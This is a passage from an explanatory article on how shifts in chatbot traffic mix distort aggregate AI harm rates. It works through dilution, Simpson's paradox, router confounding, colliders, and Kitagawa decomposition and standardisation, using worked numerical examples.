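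The researchers checked both steps against other labels. More than 95% of Opus's grades fell within one level of the human grade. That is a loose standard for a four-level scale, since a model could meet it while often confusing moderate cases with severe ones. The screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations that had moderate or severe potential or a related risk factor, so the published rates probably miss some cases.

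The most common severe category was potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably a lower bound, because misled users may not realise they were misled or may never return to the conversation.

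The rate of moderate or severe potential was lowest in software, which made up about 40% of conversations. It was highest in relationships and lifestyle, at about 8% in the paper and 9.5% in a chart in Anthropic's summary. The technical conversations that the screening model removed apparently still count in the denominator, because the researchers report rates as shares of randomly sampled conversations.

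The subjects overlap, so a reader can't calculate the overall rate by multiplying each subject's rate by its share and adding the results. In Anthropic's chart, the shares of the five most common subjects add up to about 135% of conversations. Dividing the traffic into software and everything else avoids the problem, because each conversation belongs to exactly one group.

Out of every 100,000 conversations, about 40,000 involve software, 60,000 do not, and 76 have severe potential to distort beliefs. Suppose software use doubled, everything else stayed the same, and software contributed no severe cases. There would then be 76 severe cases in 140,000 conversations, and the rate would fall from 0.076% to about 0.054%. Anthropic could report a 29% improvement even though the number of severe cases had not changed. The result would be similar, at 0.056%, if the added software conversations had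 a tenth of the average rate.

Removing low-risk traffic raises the rate. If all software conversations moved from Claude.ai to a separate coding product, Claude.ai would have 76 severe cases in 60,000 conversations, and its rate would rise to 0.127%. Sharma and colleagues studied only consumer conversations on Claude.ai, so a repeat of their study would show this rise. A combined rate for both products would stay at 0.076%, provided the move didn't change the number of conversations. Some of this migration has already happened. According to Anthropic, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai between August 2025 and February 2026, and rose by 14% in API traffic.

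### How the traffic mix has moved

OpenAI publishes similar data about ChatGPT. The October 2026 release covers 1 million messages a month from adults on consumer plans. A language model sorts the messages by topic and purpose. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) and *ChatGPT Data* (Search Engine Journal, 2026) report several of the figures below. The programming and media figures come from *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026).

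| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Seeking information | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |

Some of these shifts offset each other. Suppose that technical and media requests never involved a particular harm, and that the rate in all other messages stayed constant. The shrinking technical share would raise the aggregate rate, while the growing media share would lower it. Other messages went from 84.5% to 86.6% of the total, so the aggregate rate would rise by only about 2.5%.

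The decline in programming doesn't show that people use OpenAI's models less for code. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, and says that its figures probably understate business and technical use. In May, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) said that Codex was probably shifting technical work toward coding agents. Consumer ChatGPT may therefore be losing low-risk traffic while OpenAI's services as a whole gain it. If so, the harm rate for consumer ChatGPT could rise while the rate for all of OpenAI's services fell, even if no model changed.

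A category's share of traffic can fall while its volume grows. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, estimated that work-related messages grew from 213 million a day in June 2024 to 716 million a year later. Their share fell from 47% to 27% because other messages grew faster, from 238 million a day to 1,911 million. Most of the shift came from changes among users who had joined at around the same time, rather than from differences between old and new users. An analyst who tried to keep the traffic mix constant by following only long-standing users would therefore still have had much of the shift in their data.

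Estimates of the mix also depend on the sampling method. Chatterji and colleagues put non-work messages at 73% in June 2025, and OpenAI's newer series puts them at 67.8% in September 2026. The share rose within each series, but comparing these two figures would suggest that it fell. Search Engine Journal found a similar gap for messages that seek information, which made up 24% of use by mid-2025 in the paper but 18.3% in June 2025 in the newer data. That gap of nearly six percentage points is large enough to hide a real change in the mix or be mistaken for one. Both sources used the same classifier instructions, but the paper drew one message from each sampled conversation, while the newer series samples a million messages a month, which may explain part of the difference.

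On Claude.ai, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. That leaves work at 46% in both months. Anthropic attributes some of the fall in coursework to winter holidays and says that new sign-ups from around February brought in more casual users.

### When the mix raises a rate

If the added traffic is riskier than average, r − R is positive and the aggregate rate rises. This can happen every weekend. In the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reported that personal use rises from around 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends, when people turn more to emotional support and medical questions.

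Suppose 50 in every 100,000 personal conversations are harmful, and 5 in every 100,000 others. On weekdays, when 35% of conversations are personal, the overall rate is 0.35 × 50 + 0.65 × 5 = 20.75 per 100,000. At the weekend, when 50% are personal, it is 27.5, or about a third higher. A developer who released a new model on a Friday and compared Saturday with Thursday might attribute the increase to the model. Comparing whole weeks would remove the weekend effect, but not the effect of slower changes in traffic. If the rates for personal and other conversations stayed the same, the rise in personal use from 35% to 42% would increase the overall rate by about 15%, to 23.9.

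Personal use is a very broad category, though, and its growth could instead lower the rate that Sharma and colleagues measured. Anthropic says that the growth included more questions about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance, which seem unlikely to distort anyone's beliefs severely. Chatterji and colleagues classified only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as about relationships and personal reflection. An analyst therefore can't tell from even a large rise in non-work use whether the riskiest kinds of conversation have become more common. That would require categories that differ in risk, and the work, personal and coursework labels are too coarse.

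Differences in mix also distort comparisons between companies. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming, while software accounted for about 40% of the Claude conversations. If software again contributes no severe cases, the rate for Claude conversations outside software is 0.127%. A service whose model behaved identically, but with only 4.2% of its traffic in software, would report an overall rate of 0.121%, which is 60% higher than Claude's 0.076%, though neither model is safer. The comparison is rough because one share counts messages and the other conversations, and because the two services' other traffic also differs.

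### Whether dilution is a gain in safety

Adding low-risk traffic does make a conversation picked at random less likely to cause harm, so a developer might argue that dilution makes the service safer. In the invented service, a reviewer would need to read about 249,000 random transcripts to find 100 harmful ones in month 1, and about 485,000 in month 2. The service may also do more good relative to the harm it causes, if the extra coding conversations are useful.

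Someone who asks the chatbot for advice about a failing marriage faces the consumer rate of 50 per 100,000 in both months. The average rate falls only because a larger share of conversations are about code. Similarly, a person who keeps up her personal conversations and adds a hundred coding sessions lowers her risk per conversation without lowering her total risk over the month.

Adding low-risk traffic lowers the average rate without reducing the risk to the most vulnerable users. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300 conversations, which would be about 300,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. They also found that the potential for distortion generally increased with the user's vulnerability. If software use doubled from 40 million to 80 million conversations a day, the share of conversations showing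 severe vulnerability would fall from 0.3% to about 0.21%, but their number and the risk in each would stay the same.

The objection would be stronger if coding replaced risky use. If people had spent time coding instead of having a tenth of the consumer conversations in month 2, there would have been 8 million fewer of those conversations and, at 50 harmful conversations per 100,000, 4,000 fewer harmful ones. That would more than offset the 1,000 harmful conversations added by the growth in coding. An operator could look for this by comparing the number of conversations in each stratum from month to month. In the example, consumer chat stays at 80 million, so there is no sign that coding replaced any of it.

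## When every part gets worse and the total improves

Dilution lowers the aggregate rate while every stratum rate stays the same. If the traffic mix shifts far enough, the aggregate can fall even though every stratum rate has risen. Suppose that coding on the invented service grows as before, from 20 million to 120 million conversations, but that the model also gets worse at both kinds of work:

| Stratum | Conversations, month 1 | Harmful per 100,000 | Conversations, month 2 | Harmful per 100,000 |
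|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 80 million | 50 | 80 million | 60 |
| Coding | 20 million | 1 | 120 million | 1.5 |
| All traffic | 100 million | 40.2 | 200 million | 24.9 |

The aggregate rate falls by 38%, although harm has become 20% more common in consumer conversations and 50% more common in coding. The number of harmful conversations also rises, from 40,200 to 49,800. The rates show Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

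### What a reversal requires

A reversal can occur only if the strata differ in risk and the traffic mix differs between the periods or models being compared. If consumer chat had kept its 80% share, the aggregate would have risen to 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 48.3 per 100,000 in month 2. If both strata had gone from 50 to 60, the aggregate would have done the same, whatever the mix.

Both conditions can hold without a reversal, because the mix also has to shift far enough. If *w* is the consumer share, the aggregate at month 2's stratum rates is 1.5 + 58.5*w*, which is below month 1's 40.2 only when *w* is below about 66%. In the example, the consumer share drops to 40%.

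An overall rate always lies between the lowest and highest rates of its parts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains, a reversal is therefore impossible if every part's rate on one side of the comparison is higher than every part's rate on the other. Otherwise, some traffic mix will produce one. The entry cites simulations in which reversals occurred in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. Safety rates are probably more prone to reversals than random tables are, because one kind of use can be fifty times as risky as another and the mix can change within months.

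The paradox can also hide an improvement. The earlier example used rates of 50 per 100,000 for personal conversations and 5 per 100,000 for others. At those rates, the rise in personal use on Claude.ai from 35% to 42% lifted the overall rate from 20.75 to 23.9. If the developer had cut both rates by 10% over the same months, the overall rate would still have risen, from 20.75 to 21.5.

Statisticians have known about such effects for over a century. According to Pearl's *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013), Karl Pearson and colleagues in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903 described associations that disappear when groups are combined. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel published an example of a full reversal in 1934. Edward Simpson's 1951 paper, which gave the paradox its name, used a treatment that appeared to help both men and women but made no difference in the combined figures. Colin Blyth first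 called it a paradox in 1972.

The best-known real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (Charpentier, 2025) reprints the data for six departments, which together admitted 44.5% of men and 30.4% of women. Yet women had the higher admission rate in four of the six. Just over half of the men had applied to the two departments that admitted the largest share of applicants, compared with 7% of the women. The reversal is incomplete, because men had slightly higher admission rates in the other two departments, but most of the gap in the totals came from where people applied.

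### Comparing models that receive different traffic

The same thing can happen when a developer compares two models in one month. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had begun to route sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. This makes sense as a safeguard, but it gives the safer models the riskier traffic. Suppose that a service has a default model and a safer model, and that its router sends most sensitive conversations to the safer one:

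| | Default model | Safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 990,000, of which 0.01% harmful | 20,000, of which 0.005% harmful |
| Sensitive conversations | 10,000, of which 5% harmful | 80,000, of which 2% harmful |
| All harmful conversations | 599 | 1,601 |
| Overall rate | 0.06% | 1.6% |

The safer model has half the default model's harm rate in ordinary conversations and less than half in sensitive ones, but its overall rate is about 27 times the default model's. If the operator retired the safer model because of that figure and sent all the traffic to the default model, the number of harmful conversations would rise from 2,200 to about 4,600.

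*Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (Dai and Wang, 2025) gives a real example from medicine, in which 700 patients received one of two treatments for kidney stones. The first treatment succeeded in 83% of cases and the second in 78%. But the second did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Its overall rate was lower because three quarters of its patients had large stones, compared with under a quarter of the first treatment's patients.

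Rankings based on overall rates also reward the wrong behaviour. Charpentier warns that a hospital can climb a league table by admitting fewer seriously ill patients. A team responsible for the default model could likewise move 5,000 of its 10,000 sensitive conversations to another model. The default model's harm rate would fall by about 40%, from 0.06% to 0.035%, with no change to the model. The rate would fall by the same amount wherever the conversations went, but sending them to the safer model would prevent about 150 harmful conversations, while sending them to a model that failed in 10% of them would add 250.

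Traffic can differ greatly between models even without a router. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a public set of conversations from a 2023 demonstration site where visitors could choose a model from a list. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) reports that 5.7% of English conversations with Claude-1 began with a risky message, compared with 10.2% for Vicuna-13b and 34.2% for Vicuna-33b. The two Vicuna models are different sizes of the same open model, yet the larger one's share was more than three times the smaller one's.

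"Risky" here covers any first message that OpenAI's moderation classifier scores above 0.01. Benign messages score close to zero, so the cutoff picks out messages with some sign of sensitive content, many of which would be harmless. Kireyev also warns that users of such sites tend to be enthusiasts and testers. The shares show how much traffic can differ between models on one site, but they wouldn't carry over to a consumer product.

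The paper doesn't report harm rates, so this example uses invented ones to show how much these shares could matter. Suppose a model behaves harmfully in 2% of risky conversations and 0.1% of others. With Claude-1's traffic, its overall rate would be 0.057 × 2% + 0.943 × 0.1%, or about 0.21%. With Vicuna-33b's traffic, it would be 0.75%. Now suppose a second model is half as harmful in both kinds of conversation. If it had Vicuna-33b's traffic and the first model had Claude-1's, its overall rate would still be 80% higher than the first model's.

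### When to adjust for the traffic mix

The stratum rates give the right answer in these examples, but not in every case. Simpson noticed that the sensible reading sometimes comes from the separate groups and sometimes from the combined table, depending on what the data represent. Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick showed in 1981 that two situations with identical numbers can call for opposite decisions, so no statistical test can determine which reading is right.

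Pearl argues that the missing information is causal. He proves that an action that makes an event more likely in every subgroup also makes it more likely overall, if the action doesn't change the subgroups' relative sizes. In the running example, suppose that a model update raised the rate in both strata, while a sales campaign brought in the extra coding traffic. The new traffic must then have lowered the aggregate rate, because the update alone would have raised it. Decomposition can show how much each contributed to the change from 40.2 to 24.9.

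A confounder is a factor that influences both sides of a comparison, such as which model a conversation gets and whether it turns out to be harmful. In the routing example, sensitivity is a confounder because the router uses it to choose the model and because sensitive conversations go wrong more often. An analyst can adjust for it by asking what would happen if each model handled all the traffic:

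rate if model *m* handled everything = sum over strata of (stratum's share of all traffic × rate of model *m* in that stratum)

The service has 1,010,000 ordinary and 90,000 sensitive conversations. If the default model handled all of them, it would produce about 4,600 harmful conversations (101 ordinary and 4,500 sensitive), a rate of 0.42%. The safer model would produce about 1,850 (50 ordinary and 1,800 sensitive), a rate of 0.17%. Comparing these rates gives the causal effect of the choice of model if sensitivity is the only confounder and the choice of model doesn't affect which conversations are sensitive.

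Kireyev found confounding of this kind in real chatbot logs. Kireyev mainly studied whether people stop using a chatbot after it refuses a request. With Koala-13b, an open model, people were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal than after an answer. But refusals mostly follow risky prompts, and people who send those are less likely to continue, regardless of the reply. Comparing similar prompts cut the difference to 3 points.

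With GPT-4o-mini, the same adjustment reversed the result in one sample. People had seemed 2 points more likely to continue after a refusal, but were about 5 points less likely when similar prompts were compared. The 95% interval runs from 11.5 points less likely to 1.8 points more likely, so the true effect could be zero.

Adjustment also requires some conversations of each kind on both sides of the comparison. Kireyev couldn't get a precise estimate for Llama-2-13b-chat because it refused 68% of risky first messages, leaving few similar prompts with answers to compare. A perfect router would make this problem worse. The default model would receive no sensitive conversations, so nobody could tell from production traffic how it would have handled them.

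Some questions don't call for adjustment because they aren't about causes. An operator deciding which model's transcripts to send to human reviewers needs the unadjusted rates. About one in 62 of the safer model's transcripts would contain a harmful conversation, compared with one in 1,670 of the default model's.

### Changes in mix that a safeguard causes

A safeguard can also prevent harm by changing which conversations take place. Suppose that a service has 900,000 ordinary conversations, of which 90 are harmful, and 100,000 sensitive ones, of which 2,000 are harmful. The operator adds a feature that puts people in crisis in touch with a counsellor, and 40,000 sensitive conversations no longer happen. Those would have included 500 harmful ones, a lower rate than the average for sensitive conversations. The other 60,000 are unchanged, and 1,500 of them are harmful.

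The harm rate in the sensitive stratum rises from 2% to 2.5% because the milder conversations are gone, while the ordinary rate stays at 0.01%. There are 500 fewer harmful conversations, and the unadjusted overall rate correctly falls from 0.209% to 0.166%. An analyst who kept the mix fixed at 90% ordinary and 10% sensitive would instead calculate a rise from 0.209% to 0.259%, and would wrongly conclude that the feature had made the service about a quarter more harmful.

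The traffic mix is a mediator here, a step through which the feature has its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with birth control pills, which can promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood but also prevent pregnancy, which is itself a cause of clots. Comparing only women with the same pregnancy status would leave out this protection and make the pills look more dangerous than they are overall.

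Whether to include such an effect depends on what the developer wants to know. The developer should hold the mix fixed to find out whether a new model responds better to a given sensitive conversation, but let it change to find out how much harm the whole safeguard prevents. Even then, the logs cover only one service. If some of the people who left took their problems to another chatbot, the safeguard prevented less harm than the developer would estimate from the logs.

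Ordinary refusals can also change the mix. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and traffic sample that Kireyev studied in detail, a refusal made people 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. When people continued, 58% of their non-empty next messages retried the refused request and 20% tried to get around the refusal with methods such as jailbreaks. A stricter model might therefore receive fewer later messages, but a larger share of them might be attempts to make it misbehave. Adjusting for the riskiness of later messages would remove part of the effect of the model's strictness.

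### Strata that the model's replies have shaped

Conversation length is a tempting way to divide traffic, since long conversations carry more risk. But the model's replies affect how long people keep talking. Suppose that a developer tests an old and a new version of a model on 10,000 comparable conversations each, and that the new version is better at bringing harmful spirals to an early close:

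| Conversations | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 8,000, of which 80 harmful (1%) | 9,000, of which 130 harmful (1.4%) |
| Long | 2,000, of which 400 harmful (20%) | 1,000, of which 250 harmful (25%) |
| All | 10,000, of which 480 harmful (4.8%) | 10,000, of which 380 harmful (3.8%) |

The harm rate has risen among both short and long conversations, while the overall rate has fallen. The running example shows the same pattern, but here the overall rate correctly shows an improvement. The new version shortened 1,000 conversations that would have been long, cut the number of harmful ones among them from 150 to 50, and made no other group of conversations more harmful. The shortened conversations were still riskier than the typical short one, so adding them raised the short rate. Under the old version they were less risky than the other long conversations, so removing them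 raised the long rate.

Stratifying by length can also create a difference between two equally safe models. Suppose 10% of users are in distress, and each model harms 10% of those users and nobody else. One model is chatty, so all its conversations are long, and 1% of them are harmful. The other is terse, and only people in distress keep talking to it, so 10% of its long conversations are harmful. Both models have an overall rate of 1%, but an analyst who looked only at long conversations would think the terse one was ten times as dangerous. Length depends on both the model and the user, which makes it what Pearl calls a collider. Restricting a comparison to one value of a collider can link two otherwise unrelated things.

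Topic labels have the same weakness if the classifier reads the whole transcript. Suppose a user asks two models about a headache. One suggests rest and water, and the classifier labels the conversation "general health". The other brings up brain tumours, the user panics, and the classifier labels the conversation "health anxiety". The second model's mistake has moved its conversation into a high-risk stratum, where a harmful outcome is expected.

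Classifying by the user's first message avoids this, because the model hasn't replied yet. That makes the risky shares in LMSYS-Chat-1M better suited to adjustment than labels based on whole conversations. When people come back, though, earlier replies may influence how they begin later conversations. In one of Kireyev's WildChat samples, 93% of conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo came from internet addresses that appeared more than once. Classifying by first message also misses risks that emerge slowly. A conversation that starts with homework and turns to suicidal thoughts after fifty messages would count as homework.

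Even a stratum based on first messages can mislead if its definition changes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the average verbal score on the SAT, a US college admission test, rose from 501 to 516 between 1992 and 2002, but the average fell within every grade group from A+ to C. Grade inflation could produce this pattern by moving the best students in each group up to the next one, which lowers both groups' averages.

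A classifier update could change safety rates in the same way. The default model has 990,000 ordinary conversations, 99 of them harmful, and 10,000 sensitive ones, 500 of them harmful. Suppose an updated classifier relabels 10,000 borderline conversations, 50 of them harmful, from ordinary to sensitive. The ordinary rate drops from 0.01% to 0.005% and the sensitive rate from 5% to 2.75%. Both rates roughly halve, but the model still has 599 harmful conversations in a million. To compare stratum rates over time, the developer would first need to label both periods with the same version of the classifier.

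### Finer strata can reverse the result again

In the routing example, the safer model failed in 2% of sensitive conversations and the default model in 5%. But the router may have missed those 10,000 conversations precisely because they were unusual. Suppose that it catches nearly all conversations in which the user states a crisis explicitly, and only half of those in which the signs are subtle:

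| Sensitive conversations | Default model | Safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 2,000, of which 1% harmful | 72,000, of which 1.5% harmful |
| Subtle | 8,000, of which 6% harmful | 8,000, of which 6.5% harmful |
| All | 10,000, of which 5% harmful | 80,000, of which 2% harmful |

After the second split, the "safer" model does worse on both kinds of sensitive conversation. It had looked better on sensitive conversations as a whole because 90% of its were explicit ones, which both models handle fairly well. If the default model had handled the same 80,000 conversations, it would have produced 1,200 harmful ones instead of 1,600. So the default model looked better overall, worse after the first split, and better again on sensitive conversations after the second.

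A more detailed breakdown is not always closer to the truth. Dai and Wang prove that, for any number of factors, one can construct data in which the conclusion reverses each time another factor is added. In their three-factor example, one option succeeds 80% of the time and the other 60%. The first option does worse in both groups when the data are split by one factor, better in all four when a second is added, and worse in all eight when a third is added. Pearl describes a simulation with five factors in which the correct answer alternates between the split and combined tables.

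These constructed examples show only that repeated reversals are possible. A developer who searched real logs for reversals might count the same one several times. For instance, if nearly all coding traffic comes from business accounts, splitting by product and splitting by account type would show the same reversal twice. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) found that between 20% and 48% of the reversals in the real datasets it examined were redundant descriptions of others.

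Small numbers are a more practical limit. In the table above, the default model's rate for explicit conversations is based on 20 harmful conversations. For subtle conversations, the two models have 480 and 520 harmful ones out of 8,000 each, a gap that could easily be due to chance. If the data is split into enough strata, some will show a difference in the wrong direction by chance.

Coarse strata have problems too. Kireyev's paper includes two WildChat samples for the same version of GPT-4.1-mini over the same months, one of general traffic and one of only risky conversations. The model refused 1.8% of risky first messages in the general sample and 14.5% in the other. GPT-4o-mini refused 13.3% and 4.0% respectively, so which model appeared stricter depended on the sample. Labelling problems may explain part of this, since a second classifier disagreed with most of GPT-4o-mini's refusal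 labels in the general sample. But the eightfold difference for GPT-4.1-mini suggests that "risky" covers very different requests, and that adjusting for this label alone would leave much of the difference in traffic unadjusted.

If a developer assigns conversations to models at random, each model gets the same mix on average, including differences nobody has thought to measure, so the developer doesn't need to find the right strata. The developer still has to avoid splitting the results by length or topic afterwards. But in the original routing example, randomly sending 1,000 sensitive conversations to the default model instead of the safer one would cause about 30 extra harmful conversations. Kireyev raises a similar objection to experiments on refusals, which would require a model to answer risky requests it would normally refuse.

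Developers can compare two models without exposing users by giving both the same stored conversations. OpenAI did this with more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, and scored its October 2025 version of GPT-5 as complying with its policies in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the previous version. That is an 89% fall in failures. OpenAI estimated that failures in challenging mental health conversations in production traffic fell by 65%. Differences in the conversations or in the grading could explain the gap. OpenAI cautions that error rates on the test set don't represent average traffic, because it chose conversations likely to make its models fail.

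## Separating a change in behaviour from a change in traffic

In the invented service, harm became more common in both consumer chat and coding, while the aggregate rate fell from 40.2 to 24.9 per 100,000. An operator who knows the harm rate and traffic share of each kind of use can calculate how much changes in the model's behaviour and in the traffic mix each affected the aggregate rate. The method comes from demography, where a country with many old people can have a higher death rate than a less healthy country with a younger population.

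### Kitagawa's decomposition

In 1955, the American demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a formula that splits the difference between two aggregate rates into two parts. Let wᵢ and rᵢ be the traffic share and harm rate of stratum *i* in month 1, and let wᵢ′ and rᵢ′ be the same quantities in month 2. Then

mix effect = sum over strata of (wᵢ′ − wᵢ) × (rᵢ + rᵢ′) ÷ 2

rate effect = sum over strata of (rᵢ′ − rᵢ) × (wᵢ + wᵢ′) ÷ 2

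The mix effect multiplies each stratum's change in share by its average rate over the two months. The rate effect multiplies each change in rate by the stratum's average share. For the invented service, the results per 100,000 conversations are:

| Stratum | Mix effect | Rate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | (0.4 − 0.8) × 55 = −22.0 | (60 − 50) × 0.6 = +6.0 |
| Coding | (0.6 − 0.2) × 1.25 = +0.5 | (1.5 − 1) × 0.4 = +0.2 |
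| Total | −21.5 | +6.2 |

The shift toward coding lowered the aggregate by 21.5 and worse behaviour raised it by 6.2, giving the observed change of −15.3. The two effects always add up to the observed change, because expanding and adding the two products for a stratum gives wᵢ′rᵢ′ − wᵢrᵢ, the change in that stratum's contribution to the aggregate.

The formula uses averages because the two changes interact. The worse behaviour would have added 8.1 if traffic had stayed as it was in month 1, and the new traffic would have subtracted 19.6 if behaviour had stayed the same. Those add up to −11.5, but the total change was −15.3, which leaves a remainder of −3.8. The remainder arises because the consumer rate rose while the consumer share shrank, so the higher rate applied to a smaller part of the traffic. Kitagawa's formula gives half of the remainder to each effect. This equal split is a convention,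 and some analysts report the interaction separately.

The mix effects of individual strata can mislead. The table gives coding a mix effect of +0.5, although growth in coding was the only change in traffic and it lowered the aggregate. Because the changes in share sum to zero, subtracting the same constant from every rate leaves the total mix effect unchanged but can change how it is divided among the strata. If the rates are measured against 32.55, the midpoint of the two aggregates, coding gets −12.5 and consumer chat −9.0, which still add up to the original total of −21.5.

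The formula can also reveal an improvement. In the earlier example, growing personal use on Claude.ai hid a 10% cut in the rate for every stratum. The rate effect there is −2.2 and the mix effect is +3.0.

A characteristic can strongly predict the outcome of individual conversations and still explain none of a change over time. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* gives the example of race and poverty. Race may strongly predict whether a person is poor, but a change in racial composition between two years may explain little of the change in the poverty rate. Similarly, whether a user is in crisis may be the best predictor of a harmful conversation, but it has no mix effect if the share of users in crisis stays constant.

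The mix effect is usually easier to estimate than the rate effect, because an operator can often count conversations by product exactly but has to estimate harm rates from graded samples. Suppose the operator grades 100,000 conversations per stratum each month, and finds 50 harmful consumer conversations in month 1 and 60 in month 2. The 95% interval for the rate effect runs from about −6 to +19, so the operator couldn't tell whether behaviour had got better or worse. The operator would need to grade about 400,000 conversations per stratum each month to distinguish an effect of 6.2 from chance.

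### Standardising to a reference mix

Direct standardisation recomputes both months' rates with one fixed traffic mix, called the reference mix. The standardised rate is the same weighted sum as in the earlier adjustment for a router, with months in place of models. The operator of the invented service could use the mix from either month:

| Reference mix | Month 1 behaviour | Month 2 behaviour | Change |
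|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 (80% consumer) | 40.2 | 48.3 | +8.1 |
| Month 2 (40% consumer) | 20.6 | 24.9 | +4.3 |

Both rows show that behaviour got worse, but the absolute increase is nearly twice as large with month 1's mix. Kitagawa's rate effect of 6.2 is the average of the two increases. The relative increases are almost the same, at 20% and 21%, because consumer chat accounts for most of the rate under both mixes.

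If the strata's rates move in opposite directions, the choice of mix can determine whether the model seems to have improved. Suppose an update lowers the consumer rate from 50 to 45 and raises the coding rate from 1 to 6. The standardised rate falls from 40.2 to 37.2 with month 1's mix, but rises from 20.6 to 21.6 with month 2's. The update lowers the overall rate for any service with more than half its traffic in consumer chat and raises it for any service with less. A single standardised rate can't show both effects, so the operator would need to publish the stratum rates.

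An operator who chooses the reference mix after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the more flattering rate, so it is better to fix the mix beforehand. But a fixed mix goes out of date. Images and other media have more than quadrupled their share of consumer ChatGPT messages since July 2024, so a series standardised to that month's mix would give harm from image requests less than a quarter of its current weight.

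Neither method can handle a kind of use that didn't exist in month 1, because it has no earlier rate. The operator can decompose the change for the strata present in both months and report the new one separately. If the invented service had also gained 20 million image conversations in month 2, with 30 harmful per 100,000, its aggregate rate would have been 25.4. The change from 40.2 would then be −14.8, with −15.3 from consumer chat and coding, which the operator could split as before, and +0.5 from the addition of images.

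### Indirect standardisation for small strata

Direct standardisation works badly when a stratum contains only a few conversations. Before the change, the service in the counsellor example had 90% ordinary conversations (0.01% harmful) and 10% sensitive ones (2% harmful), so its overall rate was 0.209%. Suppose the developer tries a new model on some business customers. The trial has 50,000 ordinary conversations, 7 of them harmful, and 20 sensitive ones, 1 of them harmful.

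With the main service's traffic mix as the reference, the trial's standardised rate is 0.9 × 0.014% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.51%, which makes the new model look about two and a half times as harmful as the old one. If the one harmful sensitive conversation had been harmless, the standardised rate would have been 0.013%, and the new model would have looked about seventeen times safer than the old one.

Indirect standardisation avoids this by applying the old model's rates to the trial's traffic:

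standardised ratio = harmful conversations observed ÷ harmful conversations expected at the reference rates

At the old rates, the trial would have produced 50,000 × 0.01% + 20 × 2% = 5.4 harmful conversations. It produced 8, so the ratio of actual to expected harmful conversations is about 1.5. Without the one harmful sensitive conversation, it would have been 1.3. If the new model were no worse than the old one, eight or more would still occur about 18% of the time. From the trial, the method uses only the size of each stratum and the total number of harmful conversations, not the rate in each stratum.

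The ratios are stable, but they aren't comparable between groups, because each one depends on its own group's traffic mix. Suppose two products both have a rate of 50 per 100,000 for consumer traffic and 2 per 100,000 for coding traffic, and the reference rates are 50 and 1. A product with 90% consumer traffic gets a ratio of 1.00, and one with 10% gets 1.15, although the model behaves identically in both.

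Weighting cannot make up for missing data, and the trial included only 20 sensitive conversations. Even if none of them had been harmful, the new model's true rate of harm in such conversations could have been as high as 14%. The ratio of 1.5 therefore applies almost entirely to ordinary conversations.

### Newer ways of attributing a change

An aggregate may depend on more than a mix and a set of rates. Harmful conversations per user, for example, equal conversations per user multiplied by the harm rate per conversation. If use rises from 5 to 8 conversations a week and the harm rate falls from 40 to 30 per 100,000 conversations, harmful conversations rise from 200 to 240 a week per 100,000 users. Kitagawa's method multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other, so heavier use added 3 × 35 = 105 harmful conversations and better behaviour removed 10 × 6.5 = 65. The U.S.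 Census Bureau's manual extends this approach to any number of factors and populations.

Vaupel and Canudas-Romo, in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, give a method for averages that change continuously, which suits a weekly safety rate. At any moment, the part of the change due to mix equals the covariance, across strata, between each stratum's harm rate and the growth rate of its share. This covariance is negative when the safer kinds of use are growing faster. Economists often use the Oaxaca-Blinder method, which uses regressions to split a difference between two groups. Recent papers have combined its name with Kitagawa's, but Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that the two methods coincide only in special circumstances.

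A more recent approach uses the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players. *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats each count in each stratum as a player. Each count's contribution is the average change in the result when that count switches from its old value to its new one, taken over every possible order of switching the counts. For a ratio such as a safety rate, the paper derives an exact formula based on a smooth path between the old and new values, which avoids going through all the orders.

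For the invented service, their formula attributes +6.7 to the growth in harmful conversations and −22.0 to the growth in coding traffic. These figures are close to Kitagawa's +6.2 and −21.5 but measure something different. In the earlier dilution example, coding growth brought 1,000 more harmful conversations although both stratum rates stayed the same. Kitagawa's rate effect is zero there, as it should be if behaviour didn't change, but their formula attributes +0.7 to the extra harmful conversations.

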